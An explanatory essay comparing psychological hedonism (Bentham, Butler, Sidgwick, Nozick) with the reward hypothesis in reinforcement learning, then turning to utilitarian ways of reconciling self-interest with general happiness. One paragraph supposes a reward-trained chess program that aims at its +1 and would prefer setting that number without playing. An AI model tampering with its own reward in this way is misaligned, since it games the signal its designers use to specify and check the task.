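# The Reward Hypothesis in Reinforcement Learning and Psychological Hedonism

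## What psychological hedonism and the reward hypothesis each claim

Psychological hedonism is the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the absence of their own pain. Its best-known defender is Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, who wrote in the 1780s that pain and pleasure govern everything people do. The reward hypothesis comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed in 2004 that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one such number, which the field calls reward.

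Psychological hedonism and the reward hypothesis look alike, and Sutton has drawn the connection himself. The Varsity's *Can artificial intelligence replicate human decision making* (2023) reports a conversation with the philosopher of mind Julia Haas in which he described moral decisions as "all hedonism, but value functions make it hedonism with foresight". A value function is a prediction of future reward. How far the resemblance goes depends on exactly what each one claims, and readers easily confuse each with similar claims.

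### Desires, egoism and hedonism

People want most things for the sake of something else. A commuter wants her train to run on time because she wants to get to work, and she wants to get to work because she wants her salary. Her desire for a punctual train is instrumental, meaning that she has it only because she believes satisfying it will serve another desire. An ultimate desire is one that a person holds for its own sake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* gives the desires for pleasure and for avoiding pain as the standard cases, and leaves open how many others there are.

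Psychological egoism is the descriptive claim that all ultimate desires concern one's own welfare. An egoist can accept that people want to help each other, as long as they want to do so because they desire some benefit for themselves. According to a well-known story, Abraham Lincoln was arguing for roughly this view when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. His companion thought that Lincoln had refuted himself, but Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there. By his own account, then, he wanted to save the piglets only as a means to his own peace of mind.

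A desire can be egoistic in this sense without being selfish, as when someone wants a well-earned nap that inconveniences nobody. A desire can also be neither egoistic nor altruistic. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in a cathedral, but not for his own or anyone else's benefit; he might even provide for it in his will. Because egoism is a claim about all ultimate desires, a single ultimate desire of this kind would make it false, but would not show that anyone is an altruist.

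Hedonism is a narrower form of egoism. An egoist can count health, knowledge or a good name as part of a person's welfare, but a hedonist counts only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* calls the view motivational hedonism and defines it as the claim that people are always and only moved by the greatest balance of pleasure over pain for themselves. "Pleasure" here covers any pleasant experience, from elation to quiet enjoyment, and "pain" includes guilt and anxiety as well as aches. The theory concerns the balance a person expects, so a man who steps into a scalding shower that he thought would be warm is not a counterexample. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, calls this traditional view inferential hedonism to distinguish it from reinforcement hedonism, which concerns how desires persist and leaves open what they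 are about.

Psychological hedonism is a claim about what motivates people. It is separate from normative hedonism, the ethical claim that only pleasure has value in itself. Someone could believe that people pursue only pleasure and find that depressing, or believe that only pleasure is good but that people keep chasing money and status instead. Bentham held both views and stated them in the same passage. Similarly, a psychological egoist need not accept ethical egoism, the claim that people ought to act in their own interest.

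### Reward and return

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which selects actions, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. A robot's motors and battery usually belong to the environment, even though they are part of the robot's body. For example, the agent might control a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, which might consist of the battery level and whether a can is in view. It then selects an action, such as searching, waiting or driving back to the charger. One step later, it receives a new state and a single number, called the reward. The designer might set the reward at +1 for each can, −3 if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot, and 0 otherwise.

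The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In current systems, the policy is often a neural network. The agent learns by changing its policy based on the rewards that followed earlier actions, so that actions followed by a high reward become more likely in the same state and those followed by a low reward become less likely.

What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. If Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, the discounted return from that step is

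Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the agent can either take a reward of 5 at once, with nothing to follow, or pass it up for a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later. The first course has a return of 5. The second has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so waiting is better. If the designer lowers γ to 0.7, the delayed reward shrinks to 0.49 × 10 = 4.9 and the agent does better to take the 5. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. At γ = 1 there is no discounting, which works for tasks that end. In a task that goes on for ever the sum may then have no limit: a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity without discounting, and to exactly 10 at γ = 0.9.

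The same action can have different results, so the agent tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that when the robot searches on a low battery, it finds a can nine times in ten, for a reward of 1, and runs out of power the tenth time, for a reward of −3. The expected immediate reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6. A value function gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect from then on under its policy. This is the foresight in Sutton's "hedonism with foresight". For example, driving to the charger earns the robot no reward, but being at the charger can have a high value because a full battery lets the robot collect many cans.

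### The reward hypothesis and its two neighbours

Sutton proposes that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...". A scalar is a single number, so a designer who wants a robot to be both fast and safe has to decide how much speed is worth how much safety and combine the two into one score.

The sentence comes from Sutton's web page "The reward hypothesis". *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) dates the page to 2004, and Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, gives the same year for Sutton's proposal. Sutton has acknowledged that the computer scientist Michael Littman suggested the idea to him, and the lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* cite a 2017 lecture by Littman alongside Sutton's page.

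Read literally, the reward hypothesis claims that any goal can be written as a reward to be maximised. For example, a designer can write the goal of getting out of a maze as fast as possible as a reward of −1 for every step before the exit, so that the shortest route has the highest return. If the designer instead gives +1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, without discounting, an agent gets the same return whether it escapes after ten steps or ten thousand, so the reward no longer favours speed. Whether every goal can be correctly written as a reward is a mathematical question, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) answer in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* by working out which conditions a goal must meet.

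The sufficiency claim is that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence. Silver and colleagues (2021) make this claim in *Reward is enough*, where they argue against the idea that each ability, such as language or perception, needs its own special goal. Their example is a squirrel that acts to maximise its food. To do that well, it has to recognise nuts and remember where it buried them, though it isn't rewarded for recognition or memory as such. Bowling and colleagues treat this claim as related to Sutton's hypothesis but distinct from it. They note, however, that Sutton's hypothesis also has an implication for building AI when combined with the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If that definition is right, and if every goal is a matter of maximising reward, then solving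 reinforcement learning would also solve AI.

According to the motivation claim, an agent trained by reward wants reward for its own sake. A chess program, for example, might receive +1 for each win during training. This reward makes some moves more likely and others less likely, but it does not settle what the trained program aims at. The program might aim at the +1, in which case it would prefer a way of setting the number to +1 without playing. It might aim at checkmate and be indifferent to the number. Or it might have only learned responses to positions, and nothing that should be called an aim.

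One of these claims can be true while another is false. A goal may be expressible as a reward even if no amount of reward maximisation would produce intelligence, and training by reward may produce a highly intelligent agent that is indifferent to reward. Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for another.

### Hedonism and the hypothesis side by side

Psychological hedonism and the reward hypothesis both put everything that matters to a choice on one scale. For the hedonist, that scale is pleasure minus pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that pleasure and pain have no common measure, since it is hard to say how many pleasant evenings would balance a broken leg. The designer of a learning agent can simply choose how much each outcome counts, but she has to put them all on one scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points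 out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals for which all options are comparable and all values share a common measure. In hedonism, a person is moved by what she believes will please her most, whereas the expected return in reinforcement learning depends on how the environment actually behaves, whatever the agent has learned about it.

Hedonism requires that the pleasure be the person's own and that she think of it as her own. Philosophers illustrate the second condition with a man who sees someone's hair on fire and wants to help, not realising that he is looking into a mirror. If his desire to help is ultimate, it concerns another person, even though the burning hair is his. A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward, but the number can depend on anything, including a hospital patient's comfort. The goal behind the reward may also belong to a designer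 who wants something done, a role with no counterpart in hedonism. Bowling and colleagues treat this case separately from the one in which the preferences are the agent's own.

Hedonists usually rely on accounts of pleasure as something felt, though they disagree about whether an experience is pleasant because of a quality in the experience itself or because of the subject's favourable attitude towards it. The definition of return does not mention experience, and the can-collecting robot's +1 is a number in a computer's memory. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) warns against equating learning with liking, even in animals. After training, the chemical messenger dopamine spikes at the cue that announces a reward, while the main pleasure, as people know from their own case, comes from consuming the reward. If so, a signal can drive learning without being the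 thing that feels good. This evidence is about brains and does not settle whether any artificial agent feels anything.

The two traditions treat time similarly. Bentham listed nearness among the dimensions that determine the value of a pleasure, along with intensity, duration and certainty. These can easily be read as the discount factor γ, the size and number of the rewards, and their probabilities. Other hedonists gave nearness no weight. In *Is Epicurus the father of Reinforcement Learning?*, Vasilaki (2017) constructs an objective from the letters of the Greek philosopher Epicurus and finds it equivalent to the reinforcement learning objective without the discount factor. So neither view requires discounting. A designer may choose γ for convenience, for instance to keep an endless sum of rewards finite, whereas a hedonist who thinks that people discount later pleasures is making a further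 claim about people.

Psychological hedonism is meant as a fact about minds. If a soldier who expects no afterlife chooses a painful death to save his comrades, the hedonist has to maintain that some expected pleasure, perhaps half a second of feeling heroic, really moved him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that hedonists still have to explain what it would mean for such a motive to "underlie" the apparent one, and what evidence could show it. Sutton's phrase "well thought of as" makes a much weaker claim. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* describes the hypothesis as a way of organising thought about goals, comparable to the expected utility hypothesis in economics. Similarly, according to Matuschak in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton's 2016 essay on the definition of intelligence adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal when thinking of it as having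 one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. By that standard a thermostat might have a goal, whether or not anything inside it resembles a desire. But Sutton's remark about moral decisions being "all hedonism" sounds like a claim about what happens in people when they decide, which is more than the 2004 wording commits him to.

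## Bentham's claim that pleasure is the only motive, and its critics

Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, printed in 1780 and published in 1789, opens with the sentence "Nature has placed mankind under the governance of two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure." Bentham adds that pain and pleasure show people what they ought to do and determine what they will do. He says that a man who claims to have escaped them remains subject to them, and that any attempt to break free only confirms their power. Bentham gives no argument for this. He dismisses the opening paragraph as "metaphor and declamation" and moves on to the principle of utility, which is to approve of actions to the extent that they tend to increase happiness.

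Bentham wrote for lawmakers, who govern partly by threatening pain. If pain and pleasure determine what people do, a lawmaker who wants to deter theft has to know how strongly a penalty will influence a thief. The fourth chapter of the *Principles of Morals and Legislation* explains how to work this out.

### Measuring a pleasure

Bentham measures a pleasure taken by itself by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness. He adds two dimensions for what follows the pleasure. Fecundity is the chance that it will lead to other pleasures, and purity is the chance that it will not lead to pains. Learning to play the piano is fecund, while a night of heavy drinking is impure. Bentham says that, strictly speaking, these two dimensions belong to the act and not to the pleasure. He later added a line of verse to help readers remember all six: "Intense, long, certain, speedy, fruitful, pure". A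 seventh dimension, the number of people who feel the pleasure or pain, matters only when an act affects more than one person.

To judge an act from one person's point of view, Bentham adds up all the pleasures it produces, both at first and later on, and subtracts all the pains. He supplies no units, so suppose that a woman rates the intensity of a pleasure from 0 to 10 for each hour it lasts. A concert tonight would give her 6 for two hours, with a 90% chance that it goes ahead, which makes 0.9 × 6 × 2 = 10.8. If it goes ahead, she will also enjoy humming the tunes all week, which is worth another 3 and adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, for a total of 13.5. A rich dinner would certainly give her 4 for three hours, or 12, but indigestion subtracts 2, leaving 10. If Bentham is right about motives, she will choose the concert because its total is higher, provided that her own expectations match these figures.

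Nearness makes no difference here because both events are tonight. It is also the hardest dimension to justify. A concert next year will be just as enjoyable as one tonight, so its distance seems to matter only because more can go wrong in the meantime.

The sum works only if the woman can say how much extra intensity makes up for an hour less of music, and how much indigestion cancels out the pleasure of the food. Bentham therefore needs a single scale for all pleasures and pains, however different. John Stuart Mill later complicated this by ranking some pleasures as higher in quality than others. Bentham did not expect anyone to go through the whole calculation before every decision, but saw it as a standard that real decisions can approach more or less closely.

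Bentham also thought that people already reason this way when they see their own interest clearly. His example is an estate in land, which everyone agrees is worth more to a man the longer he will hold it, the more certain he is to get it and the sooner it will come to him. But Bentham admits that nobody considers how intense the pleasures from the land will be, because that depends on what each owner does with it. The example therefore supports the dimensions that people can measure in years or estimate as odds, but not intensity, which has no unit. It also does not show that the owner is after his own pleasure, since a man who wanted the land only for his children's sake would care just as much about how long he could keep it.

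### How strictly Bentham meant it

The book's opening sentence does not specify whose pleasure moves people, and scholars disagree about how strictly Bentham held that it is always their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls him only "arguably" a psychological egoist. The best evidence for the strict reading is Bentham's statement, quoted in Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* (1874), that every person on every occasion does what he thinks at that moment will contribute most to "his own greatest happiness".

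Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher who rejected psychological hedonism, doubted that any of its defenders in his own day would accept this without qualification. He thought they would agree with Mill that people often choose a nearer pleasure they know to be the lesser one, as when someone ruins his health for an indulgence. On this weaker version, only a person's own pleasure and pain move him, but he does not always choose what he expects to bring him the most pleasure overall.

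Bentham's opening paragraph allows an even looser reading, in which pleasure could cause people's actions without being what they aim at. He writes that a "chain of causes and effects" is fastened to the throne of pain and pleasure. He also says that most people embrace the principle of utility on most occasions without thinking about it, which might suggest that they care about more than themselves. But he adds that they may use it only to judge actions and not to guide their own, so the remark doesn't establish that they do.

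Bentham mostly assumed his claim, so the case for it has come largely from others, and the usual argument is that hedonism is simple. Fieser (2001), in *Egoism vs. Altruism*, reconstructs a version of this argument for egoism in general from the work of the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes explained pity as imagining the same calamity happening to oneself, and charity as enjoying the proof of one's own power to help. If self-interest can explain even pity and charity, there seems to be no need for a second kind of motive. But simplicity favours a theory only if it explains the facts as well as its rivals do, and critics argue that hedonism does not.

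### Butler's argument from food and stones

The most famous argument against hedonism comes from Joseph Butler's *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), which predates Bentham's book. Butler, an Anglican clergyman who later became a bishop, complained that his contemporaries made a show of caring only about self-interest. He distinguished self-love from what he called particular passions. Self-love is a person's general desire for his own happiness, to which other things are only means. A particular passion, such as hunger, ambition, revenge or love of one's neighbour, is a desire for some external thing, whether or not getting it makes the person happier on the whole.

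The argument runs as follows:

1. People enjoy getting some things and not others. Eating food is pleasant, for example, but swallowing a stone is not.
2. The reason is that people have an appetite for food and no appetite for stones.
3. So the appetite has to exist before there can be any pleasure in satisfying it, and it is an appetite for food, not for pleasure.
4. Therefore people desire some things other than pleasure.

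Butler adds that a person who had only self-love could not be happy, because happiness consists in satisfying the particular passions. In his essay *Psychological Egoism* (1958), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg similarly argues that saving the piglets could not have brought Lincoln peace of mind if he had cared nothing for them.

Sidgwick agreed with Butler's conclusion but thought Butler had overstated his case. Sidgwick enjoyed many sights, sounds and smells without any earlier desire that he could detect. Someone who walks past a bakery, for example, can enjoy the smell without having wanted to smell bread. A hedonist can make a similar reply to Feinberg. Perhaps the squealing distressed Lincoln without any earlier desire on his part, as a smoke alarm might, and he wanted it to stop.

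A more serious problem is that Butler's argument does not show which desires are ultimate. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson make this objection, although they themselves reject hedonism on evolutionary grounds. A hedonist can say that a woman wants pleasure and wants food because she expects it to give her pleasure. When she eats, she gets the pleasure she was after. Her desire for food is real, and she would get no pleasure from a stone, but the desire is instrumental. To rule this out, Butler would have to assume that some people want food for its own sake, which the hedonist denies.

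Butler's argument undermines a common reason for believing in hedonism, which is that people usually feel pleased when they get what they want. Feinberg borrows the psychologist William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal throughout its voyage even though burning coal isn't the purpose of the voyage. Similarly, pleasure might accompany every success without being what anyone was trying to achieve.

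Sidgwick tried to show that the desire for food is separate from the desire for pleasure by examining his own hunger. He found a direct impulse to eat, which often accompanied the thought of the pleasure of eating but did not depend on it. A gourmand also wants that pleasure, so he may do things to make himself hungrier, or hold back so that the meal lasts longer. This difference in behavior is good evidence that there are two desires. But the evidence that the first is ultimate still depends on Sidgwick's report of his own mind, and psychologists have since found that people cannot reliably report many of their own motives.

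The hedonist can reply that people pursue pleasure unconsciously. Sidgwick conceded that this is hard to disprove, but pointed out that it is just as hard to prove. Every action has many effects, and if people can be unaware of their aim, there is no reason to single out pleasure as the effect they were pursuing. The organism's survival would be at least as plausible an aim.

### Whether any behaviour could refute the theory

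If a woman gives away her savings, a hedonist can say she expected to enjoy giving, and if she keeps them, he can say she expected to enjoy having the money. But if he assumes that whatever she does is what she expected to please her most, no behaviour could refute his theory, and he could not use it to predict what she will do.

Butler had already seen a form of this problem. If people call every desire "self-love" because it belongs to the person who has it, he wrote, "no creature whatever can possibly act but merely from self-love". But they would need new words for the difference between a man who coolly works out what is good for him and a man who ruins himself for revenge. Sidgwick found the same problem with the word "pleasure". Saying that a man does as he pleases usually means only that he chooses what he does. If "pleasant" means only "attractive enough to choose", the claim that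 people choose what is pleasant is true but trivial. Mill had written that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same fact. Sidgwick replied that nobody could then deny the claim without self-contradiction, so it was odd of Mill to ask his readers to check it by observing themselves.

Feinberg turns the ambiguity into a dilemma. If pleasure means pleasant sensations, such as the warmth of a hot bath, hedonism can be tested, but it is plainly false. Nobody believes that the Christian martyrs faced the lions for the sake of pleasant sensations. If pleasure means satisfaction at getting what one wants, hedonism is the claim that people want only satisfaction. But satisfaction must come from fulfilling some desire, which on this view is itself a desire for satisfaction, and so on without end.

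A hedonist can escape this regress by accepting that some pleasures depend on an earlier desire and others don't. As Sidgwick said against Butler, some things, such as sweet tastes and warm baths, are pleasant even if we didn't desire them beforehand. People can want these directly and want other things as a means to them. The hedonist also has to treat pleasure as a feeling that exists independently of what a person chooses, so that a single ultimate desire for something other than pleasure would refute the claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends egoism in this way, and adds that believers in altruism face the same difficulty because they also have to infer people's ultimate motives from what they do and say.

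This is a good reply, but it means the hedonist can no longer explain away every counterexample by inventing a hidden pleasure. He needs independent reasons to think the pleasure existed and was the motive. Sidgwick describes one kind of evidence that could count against hedonism. When someone else's suffering distresses us, the easiest remedy is often to think about something else. If Lincoln wanted only peace of mind, and could have got it by chatting to his companion for the next few miles, he had no reason to climb down into the mud. Since the 1980s, the psychologist C. Daniel Batson and others have designed experiments to separate selfish from unselfish explanations of why people help those they feel empathy for. Batson concluded that empathy produces an ultimate desire for the other person's welfare.

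Some of the theory's appeal may come from a similar claim that is easier to believe. *The Truth in Psychological Egoism* attributes the appeal of egoism mainly to its ambiguous wording. It proposes instead that a person will keep up an activity only if it satisfies what she perceives to be in her own interest. A nurse who had always worked for her patients' sake might still give up nursing if it brought her nothing but misery. Like reinforcement hedonism, this claim leaves open what people want.

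### The paradox of hedonism

Butler also noticed that people who think constantly about their own happiness tend not to find it. They worry more and overlook pleasures that others are free to enjoy. Sidgwick called it the "fundamental paradox of Hedonism" that the desire for pleasure defeats its own aim if it becomes too strong.

Sidgwick's best example is a competitive game. Before it starts, an ordinary player doesn't care about winning and wants only an exciting contest. But the contest won't be exciting unless she comes to want to win and becomes absorbed in that desire while she plays. If she keeps checking how much she is enjoying herself, the excitement fades. Sidgwick thought the same was true of business, study and art, but that it hardly applied to passive pleasures such as a warm bath.

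Feinberg uses the paradox of hedonism to argue against psychological hedonism. He imagines a man called Jones who has no interest in knowledge, nature, art, sport, religion or other people, and wants only to be happy. Jones will almost certainly fail. Feinberg concludes that since some people are happy, they must have strong desires for things other than their own happiness.

Sober and Wilson reply that hedonism describes what people want, whether or not they get it. If everyone were like Jones, the theory would be true and everyone would be miserable. This is correct, but Feinberg starts from the fact that some people are happy, so the hedonist has to explain how they came to be happy.

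Sidgwick concluded that the pursuit of pleasure limits itself but need not defeat itself. A sensible pleasure-seeker can stop thinking about pleasure for a while, become absorbed in something else, and consider her own happiness again later, as people often do with hobbies. Even someone who began by caring only about pleasure could develop other interests, because working hard at something usually makes people care about it. Sidgwick describes a man who takes up scientific or charitable work because he is bored, finds it tedious at first, and ends up wanting it to succeed.

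However, Sidgwick was defending the ethical view that a person ought to seek her own greatest pleasure, and his solution is less useful to someone who thinks that people already want nothing else. Suppose the bored man comes to care about the people he helps. Sidgwick held that such a desire is for their good, not his own, even if he cultivated it for selfish reasons. If so, Sidgwick's solution gives the man an ultimate desire that psychological hedonism rules out.

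The hedonist's best answer is that a desire can guide a person without occupying her attention. Someone driving home does not think about home at every junction, but she would turn round if she learned that her family had gone elsewhere. In the same way, the absorbed artist might be painting for pleasure without thinking about pleasure. This answer can be checked, at least roughly. If it is right, the artist should lose interest once she is convinced that finishing the picture will bring her less pleasure than stopping, however much she admires the picture.

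### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined that scientists had built a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A man who plugs in floats in a tank with electrodes attached to his brain, and it seems to him that he is writing a great novel or making a friend. He chooses his experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time, and in the tank he believes they are really happening. He needn't stay outside to look after anyone, because they can plug in too. Nozick asked whether we would plug in for life.

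Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug in, and gave three reasons why they might. People want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality that other people did not make. Nozick then imagined a second machine, which would turn its user into whatever sort of person he wanted to be. He thought people would still not use it and then plug in to the first machine.

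Philosophers disagree about what the example proves. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares the passage to a Rorschach test, since different readers find different arguments in it. When Nozick returned to the machine in 1989, he presented it as a question about value, asking whether how a life feels from the inside is all that matters about it. The example also bears on what motivates people. If someone refuses the machine while believing it would give her far more pleasure than ordinary life, she is motivated by something other than the greatest expected pleasure.

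One hedonist reply is that people who refuse don't fully accept the terms. They may worry that the machine will break down, or be unable to imagine being fooled so completely. Nozick cannot make his readers feel sure that the machine works just by stipulating it. He also did not observe anyone making the choice, so he had only his readers' predictions of what they would choose.

The hedonist can also say that the thought of the tank is unpleasant now, and that people refuse in order to avoid that feeling. Nozick anticipated this and asked what a few moments of distress are compared with a lifetime of bliss. His answer works against the strict claim, which Sidgwick quoted from Bentham, that people always choose what they think will make them happiest overall. It works less well against Mill's weaker version, because if people often take a smaller pleasure when it is nearer, they may also refuse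 a lifetime of bliss to avoid a moment of horror.

But the hedonist still has to explain why the thought of the tank is horrible. Nozick's 1989 discussion suggests an answer through the example of a man who is proud of his work and happy with his family, but whose friends only pretend to admire him, whose wife is unfaithful and whose children detest him. He never finds out. Nozick observes that few people would want such a life for their own children, however pleasant it felt. The man enjoys his family's love because he thinks it is real, and he wants it to be real. A hedonist can insist that the man wants real love only because believing in it is pleasant. In that case, if he could choose between real love and a perfect imitation, knowing he would forget the choice, he should take whichever would feel slightly better.

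## From each person's pleasure to the general happiness

Bentham thought people are moved only by their own pleasure and pain, but also that the right action is the one that most increases the happiness of everyone it affects. John Stuart Mill put this demand more sternly, requiring a person to be "as strictly impartial as a disinterested and benevolent spectator" between his own happiness and other people's. If people pursue only their own pleasure, it is hard to see why any of them would be so impartial.

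Suppose a farmer's land lies upstream of ten neighbours. If she diverts all the water to her own fields, she gets 5 units of pleasure and her neighbours get none. If she shares it, she gets 4 and each neighbour gets 2. An egoist in her position would divert the water, because 5 is more than 4. A utilitarian would share it, because sharing produces 4 + 10 × 2 = 24 units in total and diverting produces only 5.

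The two answers differ because of the seventh dimension in Bentham's calculation, the number of people affected, which he called extent. Bentham tells the lawmaker to use the other six dimensions to work out the balance of pleasure over pain for each person affected, and then to add up the balances. Those six can all influence the farmer, since they concern her own pleasure. Extent adds 20 to the total but nothing to her pleasure, unless she enjoys seeing her neighbours prosper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* attributes to Bentham the view that other people's pleasures can move us only insofar as we take pleasure in them.

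The French historian Élie Halévy published a history of Bentham and his followers between 1901 and 1904, and divided their solutions into three kinds. Under the natural identity of interests, people who look after themselves already serve everyone else. Under the fusion of interests, sympathy makes other people's happiness part of each person's own. Under the artificial identification of interests, somebody arranges rewards and punishments so that serving others is in each person's own interest. Halévy's reading of the utilitarians remains controversial. According to *Elie Halévy and philosophical radicalism*, Jean-Pierre Dupuy called Halévy a "bad interpreter" of the utilitarians in the afterword to a 1995 reprint of the book. But the division is still a good way to sort the proposals.

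### Reward and punishment after death

The oldest of these solutions relied on God. John Gay, an English clergyman, proposed it in a short dissertation on virtue in 1731. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The History of Utilitarianism* explains, Gay listed four sources of obligation: the natural consequences of actions, the obligation to be virtuous, the civil law and the authority of God. He argued that only God's authority covers every case, because only God can always make a person happy or miserable. If the farmer diverts the stream at night, the magistrate may never find out and her neighbours may blame the weather, but God will know. Since God wants mankind to be happy, she can secure her own eternal happiness only by promoting the happiness of mankind.

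William Paley's textbook *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785) made this position widely known. Paley defined virtue as doing good to mankind in obedience to God's will and for the sake of everlasting happiness. In his view, prudence and duty both involve weighing what one stands to gain or lose, but duty also includes gains and losses in the next world.

This makes sharing the water in a firm believer's interest, even if he is a complete egoist, because no amount of water is worth an eternity of misery. But it gives an unbeliever no reason to share, and a believer may still take the water if he prefers a small pleasure today to a large one later. The reason to share also depends on what God wants. If God wanted cathedrals, egoists would have an equally strong reason to build them and let their neighbours starve.

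The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that God is essential to Gay's theory. That doubt is fair for the theory's standard of right and wrong, since an action can increase happiness whether or not God approves of it. But Gay needed God to give people a motive to do right, and utilitarians who left God out had to find another motive.

### The legislator

Bentham used the word "sanction" for any source of pleasure or pain that gives force to a rule. His four sanctions closely match Gay's four obligations, and he illustrated them with a man whose property burns down. If the man forgot to put out his candle, the fire is a punishment from the physical sanction, which is the ordinary course of nature. If a magistrate ordered the fire, it comes from the political sanction. If the neighbours disliked his character and refused to help him put the fire out, it comes from the moral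 sanction, which is public opinion. If God sent the fire in anger, it comes from the religious sanction.

A legislator controls the political sanction directly. Suppose the law punishes anyone who diverts the stream, and the penalty reduces the farmer's pleasure by 1.5 units. Diverting is now worth 3.5 to her, so she shares. Any penalty above 1 is enough if she is certain to be punished. If only one offender in four is punished, the penalty has to be above 4. Bentham's rule for lawmakers is that the less certain a punishment is, the heavier it should be.

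He also regarded punishment as an evil in itself, because the offender's pain counts as much as anyone else's. If the farmer diverts the stream anyway and suffers the penalty of 1.5, total happiness falls from 5 to 3.5. The penalty does good only if it deters her or someone else.

Bentham applied the same idea to people with public responsibilities. In his plan for a model prison, the Panopticon, the private contractor who ran it would receive a fixed sum for every prisoner expected to die that year and pay back the same sum for every prisoner who did. If the sum were £10 and the forecast ten deaths, a contractor who lost only six prisoners would keep £40. He would therefore have a reason to keep prisoners alive even if he didn't care about them. But the scheme would reward him only for keeping them alive, so the authorities would need further payments or penalties to make him keep them warm.

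This solution fits psychological egoism best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* notes that if egoists are right about motives, the only way to get people to help each other is to give them selfish reasons to. But the law can't cover everything. Bentham admitted that a person's own interests are the only ones he always has adequate motives to consider. He thought people also have some motive to consider others, because they feel sympathy and want friends and a good reputation, but he didn't claim that this motive is always strong enough.

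The legislator is a person too, and on Bentham's theory he will pass whatever laws suit him. Bentham and his allies, the Philosophical Radicals, came to favour democratic reform because a ruler who has to win the next election has a selfish reason to please the voters. But the voters are also egoists. Suppose that six of eleven villagers vote for a law that gives each of them 3 units of happiness and takes 4 from each of the other five. The law passes, but total happiness falls, because the majority gains 18 units and the minority loses 20. Mill later made this danger, the tyranny of the majority, a central theme of *On Liberty*.

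### Markets and natural harmony

Some writers thought that private and public interests already agreed. The Earl of Shaftesbury, an early eighteenth-century English philosopher, claimed that nature has made it in each person's private interest to work for the general good, so anyone who stops doing so damages his own happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to tell whether he thought people should help others because doing so benefits the helper, or because it is right and fortunately benefits the helper too.

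Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) gave a more definite mechanism. The baker sells bread to earn a living, and his customers eat without relying on his kindness. Smith did not think people were purely selfish, but this kind of market could work even if they were.

The farmer's neighbours could also use a market to get her to share, which requires neither a law nor sympathy. Sharing leaves her 1 unit worse off, so they need to offer her something worth more than 1. If each neighbour gives up 0.2, she receives 2, which makes sharing worth 6 to her, and each neighbour is still 1.8 better off.

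However, each neighbour does best if only the others pay. Nine contributions of 0.2 come to 1.8, which is still enough to persuade the farmer, so the tenth neighbour can keep his money and enjoy the water. If they all reason this way, the farmer receives nothing and diverts the stream. The neighbours may also be too poor to pay her, and people not yet born can't make an offer.

Halévy thought that Bentham's school relied on two incompatible principles, an artificial identification of interests in law and a natural identity of interests in economics. The two principles don't seem to contradict each other, since a legislator can leave the bread trade alone and still punish burglary. The economist Friedrich Hayek objected to the division for a different reason. He argued that markets harmonise interests only because of institutions such as property, which grew up gradually and are neither natural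 nor deliberately designed. If Hayek is right, the baker's self-interest serves the public only in a society where he can't simply take his customers' money.

### Sympathy and education

If the farmer is glad when her neighbours do well, she may share without any threat or payment, even if her sympathy is slight. Suppose she feels a small fraction of each neighbour's pleasure as her own. If she shares, they gain 20 units altogether and she loses 1, so she will share if the fraction is above one twentieth.

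But people sympathise much more with some than with others. Suppose that diverting the stream would also give her daughter 3 units, and that she feels her daughter's pleasure in full but only a tenth of each neighbour's. Diverting is now worth 5 + 3 = 8 to her, and sharing is worth 4 + 2 = 6. She therefore diverts, although total happiness would be 24 if she shared and is only 8 if she diverts. Without any sympathy, a penalty above 1 would have stopped her, but now it has to be above 2. Sidgwick raised this difficulty, noting that morality sometimes asks people to sacrifice the happiness of those they love most, and that sympathy then makes it harder to do what is best for everyone.

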